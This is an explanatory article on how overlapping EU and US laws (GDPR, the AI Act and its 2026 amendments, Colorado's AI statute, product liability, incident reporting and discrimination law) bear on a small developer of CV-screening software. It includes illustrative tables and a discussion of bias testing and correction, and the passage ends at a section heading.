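# How overlapping laws affect AI developers who try to comply

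## The laws that apply to one AI system at the same time

An AI system that affects people's lives usually falls under several laws at once. Data protection law governs the personal information that goes into it. Product liability law determines who pays when a defective product injures someone. Discrimination law forbids employers, lenders and landlords to treat people worse because of traits such as sex or ethnic origin, whether a person or a program makes the decision. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules without AI in mind, but since 2024 they have added laws specifically about AI, including the European Union's AI Act and narrower laws in several US states. Laws overlap when two or more of them govern the same act, system or record of one developer.

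Businesses commonly have to follow several laws at once, as a restaurant does with fire, hygiene and employment law. The complaint about AI is more specific. It is that the laws repeat or contradict one another, and that this burdens the developers who take them seriously.

A hypothetical company with a dozen employees sells CV-screening software. The software reads job applications, scores them against the job description and gives the recruiter a ranked list. It runs on a large language model that the company rents from a much bigger firm. The customers are employers in Colorado and Germany, including one German city government.

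### Four bodies of law

In Germany the main privacy law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It puts most duties on the "controller", here the employer, who decides why and how to use the applicants' data. The developer is normally a "processor", which must follow the employer's instructions, keep the CVs secure and help the employer with a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the analysis that the GDPR requires before risky processing of personal data. If the developer uses its customers' CVs to train its own product, it becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal basis. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists recruitment software among the systems that trigger this restriction. The restriction may apply even if a human recruiter makes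 the final decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where lenders relied heavily on it, and an applicant's score seems much the same.

The United States has no federal equivalent. Colorado's Privacy Act gives consumers rights over their data, but its definition of a consumer leaves out people acting as job applicants. California's privacy law does cover them, so the company's compliance work would grow again when it gained its first large Californian customer.

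The EU's revised product liability directive, 2024/2853, covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. It imposes strict liability, meaning that the maker of a defective product pays for the harm regardless of fault. It compensates only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data, so it does not cover a rejected applicant's lost salary or discrimination as such. The directive therefore exposes the maker of CV software to little liability, and the maker of, say, a program that doses insulin to far more. In the United States, product liability is mostly state tort law, which combines strict liability with negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all, and they seldom award damages in tort for purely financial loss.

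In Germany, a rejected applicant can sue the employer in a labour court under the General Equal Treatment Act. The developer usually becomes involved afterwards, when the employer tries to recover its money. American law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected trait) from disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more. In Colorado, the developer can also be a defendant. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires courts hearing discrimination claims under state law to divide fault between the developer and the "deployer", the business that uses the software, according to each one's share. The developer is liable only for uses that it intended, marketed or contracted for. The statute voids contract clauses that shift liability for one side's own discriminatory conduct to the other.

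Laws about AI itself also apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk system, the category with the strictest rules short of a ban. As the "provider" of such a system, the company must run a risk management process, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, keep a quality management system and register the product in an EU database. For recruitment software, the company does its own conformity assessment, without an outside certifier.

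None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. If the company puts its screener on the market before December 2027 and does not significantly redesign it, private employers can keep buying it and the high-risk duties never start. A significant redesign starts them immediately. For the city government, the duties start by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

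Colorado's law is less demanding and takes effect sooner, on 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data to produce output, such as a score or ranking, and that "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone. The developer must tell each employer what the software is for, which uses are harmful, what categories of data trained it, where it fails and how a human should review its output. The developer must also announce material updates and keep records for three years. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool, explain an adverse decision within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties.

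The January date is less firm than it looks. The statute gives the attorney general until that same day to finish the detailed rules, and the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed its first formal draft only on 11 August. The AI company xAI has also challenged Colorado's earlier AI law in federal court. The court ordered the attorney general not to enforce that law, or any replacement passed in the same session, until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as still suspended.

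| Law | Who enforces it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Data protection authorities; applicants in court | 25 May 2018 |
| Colorado Privacy Act | Attorney general and district attorneys | 1 July 2023 |
| EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 | Injured people in national courts | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| US tort law | Injured people in state and federal courts | Already in force |
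| German General Equal Treatment Act | Applicants in labour courts | 2006 |
| US and Colorado discrimination law | Federal and state civil rights agencies; applicants in court | Already in force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | State attorney general only | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | National market surveillance authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | National market surveillance authorities | 2 August 2028 |

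The firm that supplies the underlying language model must follow a separate set of rules. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has been in force since 2 August 2025 and imposes extra duties for models that carry "systemic risk". According to Nannini and colleagues, these include any model whose training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), plus others that the Commission designates. Their developers must test for and reduce large-scale dangers, report serious incidents, and answer to the Commission's AI Office in Brussels. California and some other US states also have frontier-model laws. These rules affect the CV company only indirectly, because the AI Act regulates the rented model and the software built on it separately, with a different firm responsible for each. If the model's maker sold a CV screener itself, the AI Office would generally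 supervise that too, whereas a national authority supervises the small company's product.

### Duplication, conflict and uncertainty

Laws that overlap can get in a developer's way by duplication, by conflict or by plain uncertainty, and the remedies differ.

Duplication is overlap in which the laws require similar work twice, in different forms or for different authorities. When the German city buys the screener, the GDPR requires a DPIA. From December 2027 the AI Act will also require a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which certain deployers, including public bodies, must carry out before using a high-risk system. Both assessments describe the same software and much the same risks to the same applicants, and the developer has to supply facts for both. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the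 European Parliament, found that the two differ in scope, supervision and procedure. Most private employers in Germany will need only the DPIA, so the duplication for this product is narrower than general complaints about it suggest.

Overlapping laws conflict when obeying one makes it harder, riskier or impossible to obey another. To find out whether the screener marks down applicants of a particular ethnic origin, the developer needs to know or infer applicants' ethnic origin. Ethnic origin, like health and religion, is special category data, which the GDPR forbids processing unless an exception applies. The AI Act now provides an exception for bias testing under strict conditions, including that no other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would work. Testing for bias therefore creates a privacy risk that the developer could avoid by not testing.

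Sometimes a business cannot tell how two laws that apply to it fit together. The rules under Colorado's Privacy Act let people opt out of some automated profiling, including for employment decisions. The new AI law borrows the Privacy Act's definition of a consumer and adds job applicants to it. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points out that the new act does not address how the two sets of rules interact when one business is subject to both. An employer in Denver that uses AI to score applicants therefore cannot tell from the statutes whether a single notice is enough, or whether an applicant may refuse the scoring. The two sets of rules may turn out to be compatible, but until someone with authority settles the question, the employer has to rely on a lawyer's best guess.

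### Careful developers and small ones

From here on, a careful developer is a firm of any size that tries to meet its legal and safety duties before anyone enforces them. Most of the public argument, and most of the relief that lawmakers grant, instead concerns a firm's size. Graux and colleagues warn that the combined burden of EU digital law may weigh more on small firms than on multinationals, which are better able to absorb it. The EU lets small and medium-sized providers run a simplified quality management system. California's rules on automated decisions do not apply to businesses below certain revenue and data thresholds, while Colorado's apply to organisations of any size (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

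None of this shows what happens to careful firms. Suppose the CV company has a rival, also with a dozen employees, that writes no documentation and waits to see whether anyone objects. Both firms get the same size-based relief, and Colorado's enforcement procedure may even favour the rival. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a violator notice and 60 days to fix the violation if a fix seems possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. A firm that never read the statute can therefore put off the cost of complying until it receives a notice, which may never come. Finding out whether being careful costs a firm more requires comparing firms of similar size that behave differently, which a survey of small businesses will not do.

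### Three claims

Critics of overlapping AI law tend to make three claims in one breath. They can be true or false separately.

One claim is that complying with several laws at once costs more than the separate costs added together. Only the extra work caused by the overlap is evidence for this, since a company would pay for GDPR and AI Act compliance even if the two laws never overlapped. Graux and colleagues judge that many of the EU's digital rules are reasonable in isolation but produce "duplicative, inconsistent or unclear requirements" when they apply to the same firm. They base this on a reading of the legal texts and don't estimate the extra cost in euros. The combination could also cost less than the sum, when work done for one law serves another. In Colorado, a lender's existing federal notice can satisfy the AI law if it contains the right information, and schools and insurers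 get similar treatment. These arrangements mostly leave out hiring, and the exemptions for insurers and health-care organisations both expressly exclude employment decisions.

Another claim is that the extra cost falls hardest on careful developers. The bias-testing conflict shows how this could happen, because only firms that test for bias face it. Whether this is true across the market depends on how often regulators and courts catch careless developers.

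The last is diversion, in which users or developers move from suppliers that comply with a rule to suppliers that do not. A recruiter who finds the screener's price and paperwork too much could paste the CVs into a general chatbot instead. Under Colorado's law, the chatbot's maker owes that recruiter no documentation unless it marketed, configured or licensed the chatbot for decisions like hiring. Recruiters can therefore switch this way, but the statute doesn't show how many do. Overlapping laws might also raise costs without diverting anyone, if employers insist on software their lawyers will approve.

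### The case for several laws

Many people who work on consumer and civil rights law would reject this framing, because each statute can supply what another lacks. For example, software might give a job applicant in Denver a low score because maternity leave left a gap in her CV. Colorado's AI law entitles her to an explanation and, where reasonable, a human review, but gives her no right to sue. State discrimination law does let her sue, but without the AI law's notice she would probably never learn that software had scored her. The Colorado General Assembly evidently intended the laws to work together, since the act preserves existing remedies, including product liability, and provides that compliance with it is no defence under any other law. A careful developer may find that last clause frustrating, but it prevents a company from defending against a discrimination claim by showing that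 it complied with the AI law.

Complaints about complexity may be aimed at more than overlap between laws. Colorado's governor criticised the state's first AI law as a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it. The narrower law that replaced it removed some overlap by dropping the duties to manage risk and assess impact, which also removed some protection. The argument has since moved to the detailed rules. At the attorney general's hearing in October, the privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations pressed for stronger rules. The US Chamber of Commerce took the other side in a letter by Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, requesting at least twelve months' grace after final publication and a narrower test of when software influences a decision. Some of the Chamber's requests do concern overlap, such as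 letting businesses disclose their data sources by category, as the Colorado Privacy Act already does, but the grace period would help a business subject to only one law just as much.

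## Duplicated assessments, documentation and incident reports

Suppose the company launches its CV screener in January 2028, a month after the AI Act's duties for hiring software begin, and sells it to the German city. Between them, they must assess the same software three times. The company carries out a conformity assessment based on a technical file. The city carries out two impact assessments, the DPIA on personal data and the FRIA on fundamental rights. A new version of the software can mean revisiting all three, and both parties may have to report a serious fault to different authorities.

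### Three assessments of one product

Before selling the screener, the company must have its own staff check the quality management system and the technical file against the AI Act's high-risk requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. The technical file explains how the company designed, trained and tested the screener and will monitor it after sale. Small firms may use a simplified form for the file, which the Commission has to supply.

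The company also writes instructions for use and gives them to every customer. They state the screener's purpose, its tested accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. Most of the information reused between the two laws comes from this document. The AI Act requires employers to use it for their DPIA, and a FRIA must also take it into account.

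The city's DPIA describes how it will process the applicants' data, assesses whether that processing is necessary and proportionate, and sets out measures to address the risks. Its FRIA describes where in the hiring process the city will use the screener, for how long and how often, and who could be harmed and how. It also describes how staff will oversee the screener and what the city will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

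| | Conformity assessment | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | GDPR | AI Act |
| Who does it | The developer, as provider | The employer, as controller, with the developer's help | Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers |
| What triggers it | Putting a high-risk system on the market | Processing that is likely to create a high risk for people | First use of a high-risk system |
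| What it examines | The product, whoever buys it | One employer's use of personal data | One deployer's use of the product |
| Who reads it | The market surveillance authority (the national product regulator), on request | The data protection authority, on request or if a high risk remains | The market surveillance authority, which always receives the results |

"High risk" means different things under the GDPR and the AI Act. Under the GDPR, the employer judges how likely and how severe the harm is in its own circumstances. The AI Act lists high-risk uses, so a CV screener is high-risk however carefully an employer handles it. Graux and colleagues point out that a system can therefore be high-risk under one law and not the other. In *The AI Act and emerging EU digital acquis* (2022), Bogucki, Engler and colleagues compared the proposed act with 14 other pieces of legislation and urged lawmakers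 to make it consistent with data protection rules. The final act doesn't settle whether classifying a system as high-risk automatically triggers a DPIA, but an employer that lets software rank applicants will almost certainly need one anyway.

Lawmakers have since reduced the duplication between the DPIA and the FRIA. The original AI Act provided only that a FRIA should "complement" an existing DPIA, and *EU Digital Laws* (2026), a comparison table published in April by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, still describes the relationship that way. The text that replaced this provision in July, marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets a deployer refer to the relevant parts of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA, and requires the AI Office's template to allow for this. The city can describe the screener, the applicants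 and many of the risks once, but it must still keep two documents current and deal with two authorities.

Other paperwork involves less duplicated work than it seems to. Graux and colleagues warn that firms will maintain parallel records, since the GDPR requires a record of processing and the AI Act requires the technical file and automatic logs. But the GDPR record is mostly a list of purposes, types of data and recipients, and a firm could take much of it from the technical file. Security requirements are harder to combine, because the GDPR requires protection "appropriate" to the risk, while the AI Act requires resilience against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data. A firm can't assume that meeting one standard meets the other.

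Makers of physical products get more help with overlapping requirements. A manufacturer whose lift contains a high-risk AI safety component writes a single set of technical documentation for the AI Act and the lift rules, and can add the monitoring the AI Act requires to its existing plans. No similar provision combines the CV company's technical file with its GDPR paperwork.

### Who reassesses after an update

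Software companies change their products often, and a company that rents its language model may have to switch models when the supplier withdraws the old version. Graux and colleagues give the example of an employer that buys a recruitment system much like this one and owes both a DPIA and a FRIA. If the provider later issues an update that materially changes the system, the provider must revisit its conformity assessment. Graux and colleagues find it "less clear if, and at which point" the employer must redo its own assessments, since the employer didn't make the change and may not see it. If everyone reassesses, the work multiplies and employers may reach different conclusions about the same update, but if only the provider does, the employer's analysis goes out of date.

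The statutes do give some guidance, in the form of a separate test for each document:

- The company needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the product's intended purpose.
- The city must review its DPIA when the risk of the processing changes.
- The city must update its FRIA when it "considers" that part of the document has changed or gone out of date.

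One update can meet some of these tests but not others. Suppose the company's original assessment allowed for a new underlying model every year and limited how far accuracy could change. A replacement within those limits is probably not a substantial modification, so the company would not need a new conformity assessment. But if the new model ranks older applicants lower than the previous one did, the risk to them has changed and the city should review its DPIA. The city will find out only if it tests the screener itself or the company tells it. The instructions for use must list the changes the company planned in advance, which helps a little. A contract clause requiring test results with every release would help more, but each customer would have to negotiate one, and Graux and colleagues expect those contracts to differ.

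The tests work worst for software whose behaviour changes between releases. Nannini and colleagues studied AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks in many steps. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. Neither its provider nor the employer would know when a reassessment was due.

Each release also reaches every customer, so a company that sells to forty employers can trigger forty DPIA reviews in a day. Graux and colleagues contrast this with ordinary product law, under which the manufacturer does the compliance work and buyers rely on it. They suggest exempting standard uses from some duties if the deployer takes specified precautions.

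### Reporting one incident

Suppose a hospital group also uses the screener. Attackers break in, copy thousands of CVs and alter the scoring so that it marks down women. The theft is a personal data breach under the GDPR. The altered scoring breaches equality law, which makes it a "serious incident" under the AI Act, a term that includes AI faults that lead to a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The hospital group may also have to report the attack under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for organisations that provide important services.

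| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The employer; the developer must alert the employer without undue delay | 72 hours after becoming aware | Data protection authority, and applicants too if the risk to them is high |
| NIS2 | The employer, if the directive covers it | Early warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report a month later | National cybersecurity response team or other competent authority |
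| AI Act, high-risk system | The developer | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
| AI Act, model with systemic risk | The model's maker | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police |

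The last two rows concern the firm that makes the underlying model. The theft of CVs would not have to be reported under SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful models, but the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) would if it caused death or injury. The law firm act legal's note *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* covers the equivalent EU duty for models with systemic risk, for which the Commission has published a separate template.

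Nobody in this example files all five reports. The hospital files two within three days, and the company files one within 15. But under the AI Act, the company's time can start running when the hospital learns of the incident, so a delay in telling the company can leave it less time to report. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidance, the deployer (here, the hospital) must report in the provider's place if it cannot reach the provider, which includes getting no answer within 24 hours. If the attack affected employers in several EU countries, it might also count as a widespread infringement, which would cut the company's 15 days to two.

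The AI Act reduces double reporting by requiring providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws to report only incidents involving fundamental rights. This helps a firm whose AI might, for example, cut off a power supply, but it does little for developers of hiring software, whose serious incidents will nearly always concern fundamental rights.

The three reports on the hospital's incident share facts but serve different purposes. The data protection authority needs to know whose data the attackers took, the cybersecurity team needs to know how they got in, and the market surveillance authority needs to know whether the AI system caused the discrimination. Graux and colleagues count a double reporting burden, or a triple one if the GDPR is included. They also note an advantage in the different deadlines, since the cybersecurity team hears quickly while the market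 surveillance authority can receive a fuller account later. When the European Commission published its draft guidance in September 2025, it asked companies for examples of how the reports interact with other regimes, so it was evidently aware of the problem. A single reporting portal, one of the proposals for aligning the rules, would end the repeated filing, but the hospital would still have to answer each authority's questions.

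### Several supervisors for the same conduct

Two authorities can also investigate the same fault when there has been no attack. If the screener had learned from the company's own training data to mark down women, the data protection authority could treat the scoring as unfair processing of personal data, and the market surveillance authority could treat it as a failure to check the training data for bias. Each could demand records and order changes, and the market surveillance authority has a right to full access to the training, validation and test data. Graux and colleagues foresee parallel investigations, repeated requests for information and inconsistent remedies. They attribute this risk partly to the GDPR giving cross-border cases a lead authority, while the AI Act relies on national market surveillance authorities and the AI Office.

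Fines can also accumulate. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviews more than 40 regulatory documents and warns that one AI decision can break several laws at once, each with its own penalty. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, and the AI Act up to 3% for most failures concerning high-risk systems. The total exposure is smaller than the sum of these maximums, because authorities applying the AI Act may add their own fine but must take into account those already imposed by others for the same conduct.

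In some fields, EU lawmakers have made one supervisor responsible for enforcing both the AI Act and other laws, or allowed member states to do so. Financial supervisors generally enforce the AI Act when banks use AI in financial services. For AI in policing, migration and the courts, each country must appoint its data protection authority, or a body that meets similar conditions, to enforce the Act. Hiring has no such rule, so a company may well answer to two regulators.

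The July amendments removed one source of repeated requests. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights now obtain AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, which collects them from the company if necessary. The amendments also require these authorities to cooperate and exchange information. But a data protection authority keeps its GDPR powers and can still approach the company directly.

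### When overlap saves work and when it adds it

The total cost of complying with several laws equals the sum of what each would cost alone, minus the work that serves more than one of them, plus the cost of reconciling their differences:

$$T = \sum_i C_i - R + K$$

Here $C_i$ is the cost of complying with law $i$ if it were the only one, $R$ is the cost saved by reusing work, and $K$ is the cost of reconciling the requirements. Reconciling includes getting legal advice on which test applies, adapting one form to fit another, and explaining to one authority why its document differs from the one another authority holds. Overlap raises the total cost only when $K$ is larger than $R$.

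Some invented numbers for the city, in hours of staff time, show how this can go either way.

| | DPIA alone | FRIA alone | Reused | Reconciling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 60 | 40 | −25 | +10 | 85 |
| Each later update | 10 | 8 | −6 | +9 | 21 |

The city spends 60 hours on its first DPIA, and the FRIA adds 25. The FRIA would have taken 40 hours on its own, so the work done for the GDPR saves 15 hours on complying with the AI Act. For updates, the overlap adds work, because the city can copy less and has to establish each time whether it must reassess at all. The FRIA review adds 11 hours to each update, but would have taken 8 alone. Five updates cancel out the initial saving, which could happen within half a year if the supplier releases monthly. If clear guidance on updates halved the reconciling time, each update would take 16.5 hours instead of 21, less than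 the 18 that two separate reviews would need.

Reusing work can also save only so much, because a developer must still do at least as much as the most demanding law requires. The work of reconciling laws has no such limit, and the number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of laws. Three laws make three pairs, and six make fifteen. Most pairs may turn out to be compatible, but a careful developer has to check them to find out.

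### The case for separate assessments

Graux and colleagues find many of these duties justifiable individually, and they don't conclude that lawmakers should simply merge the assessments. They argue that the differences between the DPIA and the FRIA come from two regulatory approaches and are not strictly a legal inconsistency. In their view, harmonising the two would reduce paperwork but risk "flattening the distinct protective rationales" of the laws.

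This argument is most convincing for the conformity assessment. The company tests its product without knowing who will use it, and the city judges one use without seeing how the product works inside, so neither could do the other's assessment. Separating the DPIA from the FRIA is harder to justify by subject matter. The GDPR already requires employers to consider risks to people's "rights and freedoms", including discrimination, so a thorough DPIA would cover much of what a FRIA requires. The larger difference is that the FRIA's results must go to a regulator, while a DPIA can stay in the city's files for years. If lawmakers merged the two, that duty would be lost unless they included it in the combined assessment.

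Rights groups oppose much of the wider simplification effort. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, argues in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the July package weakens the AI Act and reopens protections that campaigners fought hard to win. ECNL, a member of that network, objects in *AI Omnibus* that lawmakers made substantive changes without a proper impact assessment.

The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) give little support for merging the assessments. They call the compliance burden "heavier than expected" and attribute it to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Both are delays in carrying out one law, and merging the assessments would fix neither. The case for merging rests mostly on comparisons of legal texts. No city has to write a FRIA before December 2027, so the hours in the table above will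 remain guesses until then.

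## Testing and correcting an AI system for bias

The duplicated assessments take the CV company time, but it can complete them all. Testing and correcting for bias is harder because a step that satisfies one law can breach another. In Europe, the conflict arises when the company tries to measure bias, which requires data that the GDPR protects more strictly than any other. In the United States, the company can usually get the data, but it faces conflicting laws when it tries to correct the bias it finds.

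### The data a bias test needs

Suppose the company wants to compare the screener's scores for men and women, for applicants of German and Turkish origin, and for people with and without a long-term illness.

The GDPR's list of special category data covers ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions, philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data and biometric data used to identify a person. Sex and age are not on the list, so in Germany the company can compare men with women on an ordinary legal basis, such as its legitimate interest in selling fair software. To compare people by origin or illness, it needs an exception from the GDPR's ban on processing special category data.

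Guessing ethnic origin from surnames doesn't avoid the restrictions on special category data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online. It held that a partner's name was special category data because it could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. A program's guess that Mehmet Yılmaz is of Turkish origin would probably count too.

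An employer could ask applicants to state their origin voluntarily, since explicit consent lifts the ban. But people must give that consent freely, and European data protection authorities doubt that job applicants can. Applicants who answer may also differ from those who skip the question, which would distort the test.

American law restricts bias testing less. Colorado's Privacy Act does not cover job applicants, and many large American employers already invite applicants to state their race and sex. Health is the exception, because the Americans with Disabilities Act generally forbids employers to ask about disabilities before making a job offer. The company can therefore test its software for racial bias fairly easily in Denver but with difficulty in Germany, and it will struggle to test for bias against ill or disabled people in either place.

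### The AI Act's exception for bias testing

The GDPR also lifts the ban for reasons of substantial public interest, provided that EU or national law sets out the purpose and the safeguards. EU lawmakers wrote Article 10(5) of the AI Act to do this for bias testing. In its original form it let the provider of a high-risk system use special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, on several conditions:

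- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes sooner.
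- The provider's GDPR records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have worked.

Several firms that might want to test for bias could not use the exception. It did not cover the employer, who holds the applications, or the maker of the underlying language model. It also did not cover developers whose software falls outside the high-risk categories. For example, a firm selling a tool that suggests wording for job advertisements might have been as worried about ethnic bias as the CV company, but it would have had no clear permission to test for it.

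Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 widened the exception, which now covers both high-risk and other systems, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the text that members approved in June. The processing must still be strictly necessary, and the bias must be of a kind that could harm people's health and safety or their fundamental rights. Parliament's earlier summary of its negotiating position listed those who would benefit from the change as providers and deployers of other systems and models, and deployers of high-risk ones. In that position, members had added safeguards to hold the wider group to strict necessity.

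The German city can now test the screener on its own applicants, but the conditions still make that laborious. The company must consider synthetic data first. It could write a thousand CVs, copy each one with only the name changed from Stefan to Mehmet, and compare the scores. This test uses no personal data and would catch a screener that reacts to names, but it would miss one that marks down foreign degrees or work abroad, because the paired CVs are identical in those respects. To detect that bias, the company needs data from real applicants, and it must record why synthetic data was not enough.

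One employer may have too few applicants from a minority for a useful test. Pooling data from all forty customers would help, but the ban on sharing stops customers that rely on the AI Act's exception from passing on the raw data. They could probably send the company totals, such as how many applicants of each origin passed, as long as the numbers are too large to identify anyone. The duty to delete the data also means testers may have to collect it again for the next version.

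### Deciding whether a gap is real

Suppose the company has its data and finds that the screener passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women. The women's pass rate divided by the men's is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Four US federal agencies adopted a guideline in 1978 under which a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 0.80, at least 40 women would have had to pass.

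The guideline is a rule of thumb, and by itself it can mislead in both directions. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, criticises the habit of computing one number and comparing it with a fixed threshold. In small groups, chance alone often produces a low ratio. In large groups, a real disparity can sit comfortably above the threshold. Some invented results, with a standard test for the difference between two proportions, show both:

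| Men passed | Women passed | Ratio | Four-fifths guideline | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | Below | About 34% |
| 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 | Below | About 3% |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,200 of 10,000 | 0.84 | Above | Far below 0.1% |

Ferrara proposes replacing the threshold with statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group. For some groups, there will be too little data to reach a conclusion. The better tests also need more of the data that the GDPR restricts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between rates of 50% and 35%, the company needs about 170 people in each group. If a minority makes up one applicant in twenty, the company would need to know the ethnic origin of some 3,400 applicants, and more if it wants to look at women within that minority.

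Never collecting data on sex or ethnicity does not solve the problem either. Ferrara points out that other features can stand in for the missing one, as a career gap can for motherhood. A model can also favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the totals balance out and the ratio is near 1.0 even though individuals in the group are still treated differently.

### Ways to close the gap

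The company now believes its 0.70 reflects a real gap, and American disparate impact law gives it a reason to act. Under Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, an applicant can point to the gap, and the employer must then show that the screening is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative.

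The screener passes anyone who scores 70 or more. The company tries several changes, again with invented results:

| Change | Men passing | Women passing | Ratio | Where sex enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | Nowhere |
| Lower the cut-off to 66 for everyone | 57 | 40 | 0.70 | Nowhere |
| Lower the cut-off to 66 for women only | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | In each applicant's result |
| Retrain, giving women's records more weight | 49 | 41 | 0.84 | In training |
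| Remove career gaps and retrain | 48 | 41 | 0.85 | Only in checking the outcome |

Lowering the cut-off for everyone lets in more people of both sexes but leaves the ratio unchanged. Lowering it only for women reaches four-fifths exactly and takes an afternoon, but it is the change most likely to get the company's customers sued. Rejecting a man who scored 69 while passing a woman who scored 67, only because of their sex, is close to a textbook case of disparate treatment. In 1991 Congress also barred employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A court would have to decide whether a CV score is such a test, but it seems easy to argue that it is.

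Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a statistical gap alone does not justify throwing out test results because of race. The city of New Haven had set exams for firefighters seeking promotion. On the lieutenants' exam, 58% of white candidates and 32% of black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.54. Almost everyone in line for immediate promotion was white. The city threw the results out because it feared a disparate impact suit, and firefighters who had expected promotion sued. The Court ruled for them by five votes to four, holding that an employer may take such a race-based step only with "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. A pass-rate gap well below four-fifths was not enough, because the city could not show that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had rejected an equally good alternative with less impact.

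On that reasoning, the screener's 0.70 would not justify separate cut-offs. But the same opinion leaves employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. Changing the features or training data looks much more like design. If the company drops career gaps as a feature, it rescores men and women by the same rule. Two men who would have passed now fail, but a man with a career gap gains as much as a woman with one. If career gaps are a poor predictor of job performance, removing them is also the less discriminatory alternative that Title VII encourages employers to look for.

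Giving women's records more weight in training carries an intermediate legal risk, smaller than that of separate cut-offs but harder to estimate. The finished model doesn't use an applicant's sex, but its developer used sex to build it, and a rejected man's lawyer would point that out.

Timing also matters, though courts have yet to work out how *Ricci* applies to software that changes every month. In that case, New Haven cancelled the results of an exam after firefighters had studied for it and taken it. Retraining software between hiring rounds changes nobody's result, but retraining it halfway through a vacancy and rescoring everyone is closer to what New Haven did. A cautious developer would keep the same version running until each vacancy closes.

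European law reaches a similar result by different reasoning. It treats the female-only cut-off as direct discrimination unless it qualifies as positive action. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women for posts where they were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because that one allowed exceptions based on the individual man's circumstances, which a fixed offset in a program does not.

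### Colorado's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination

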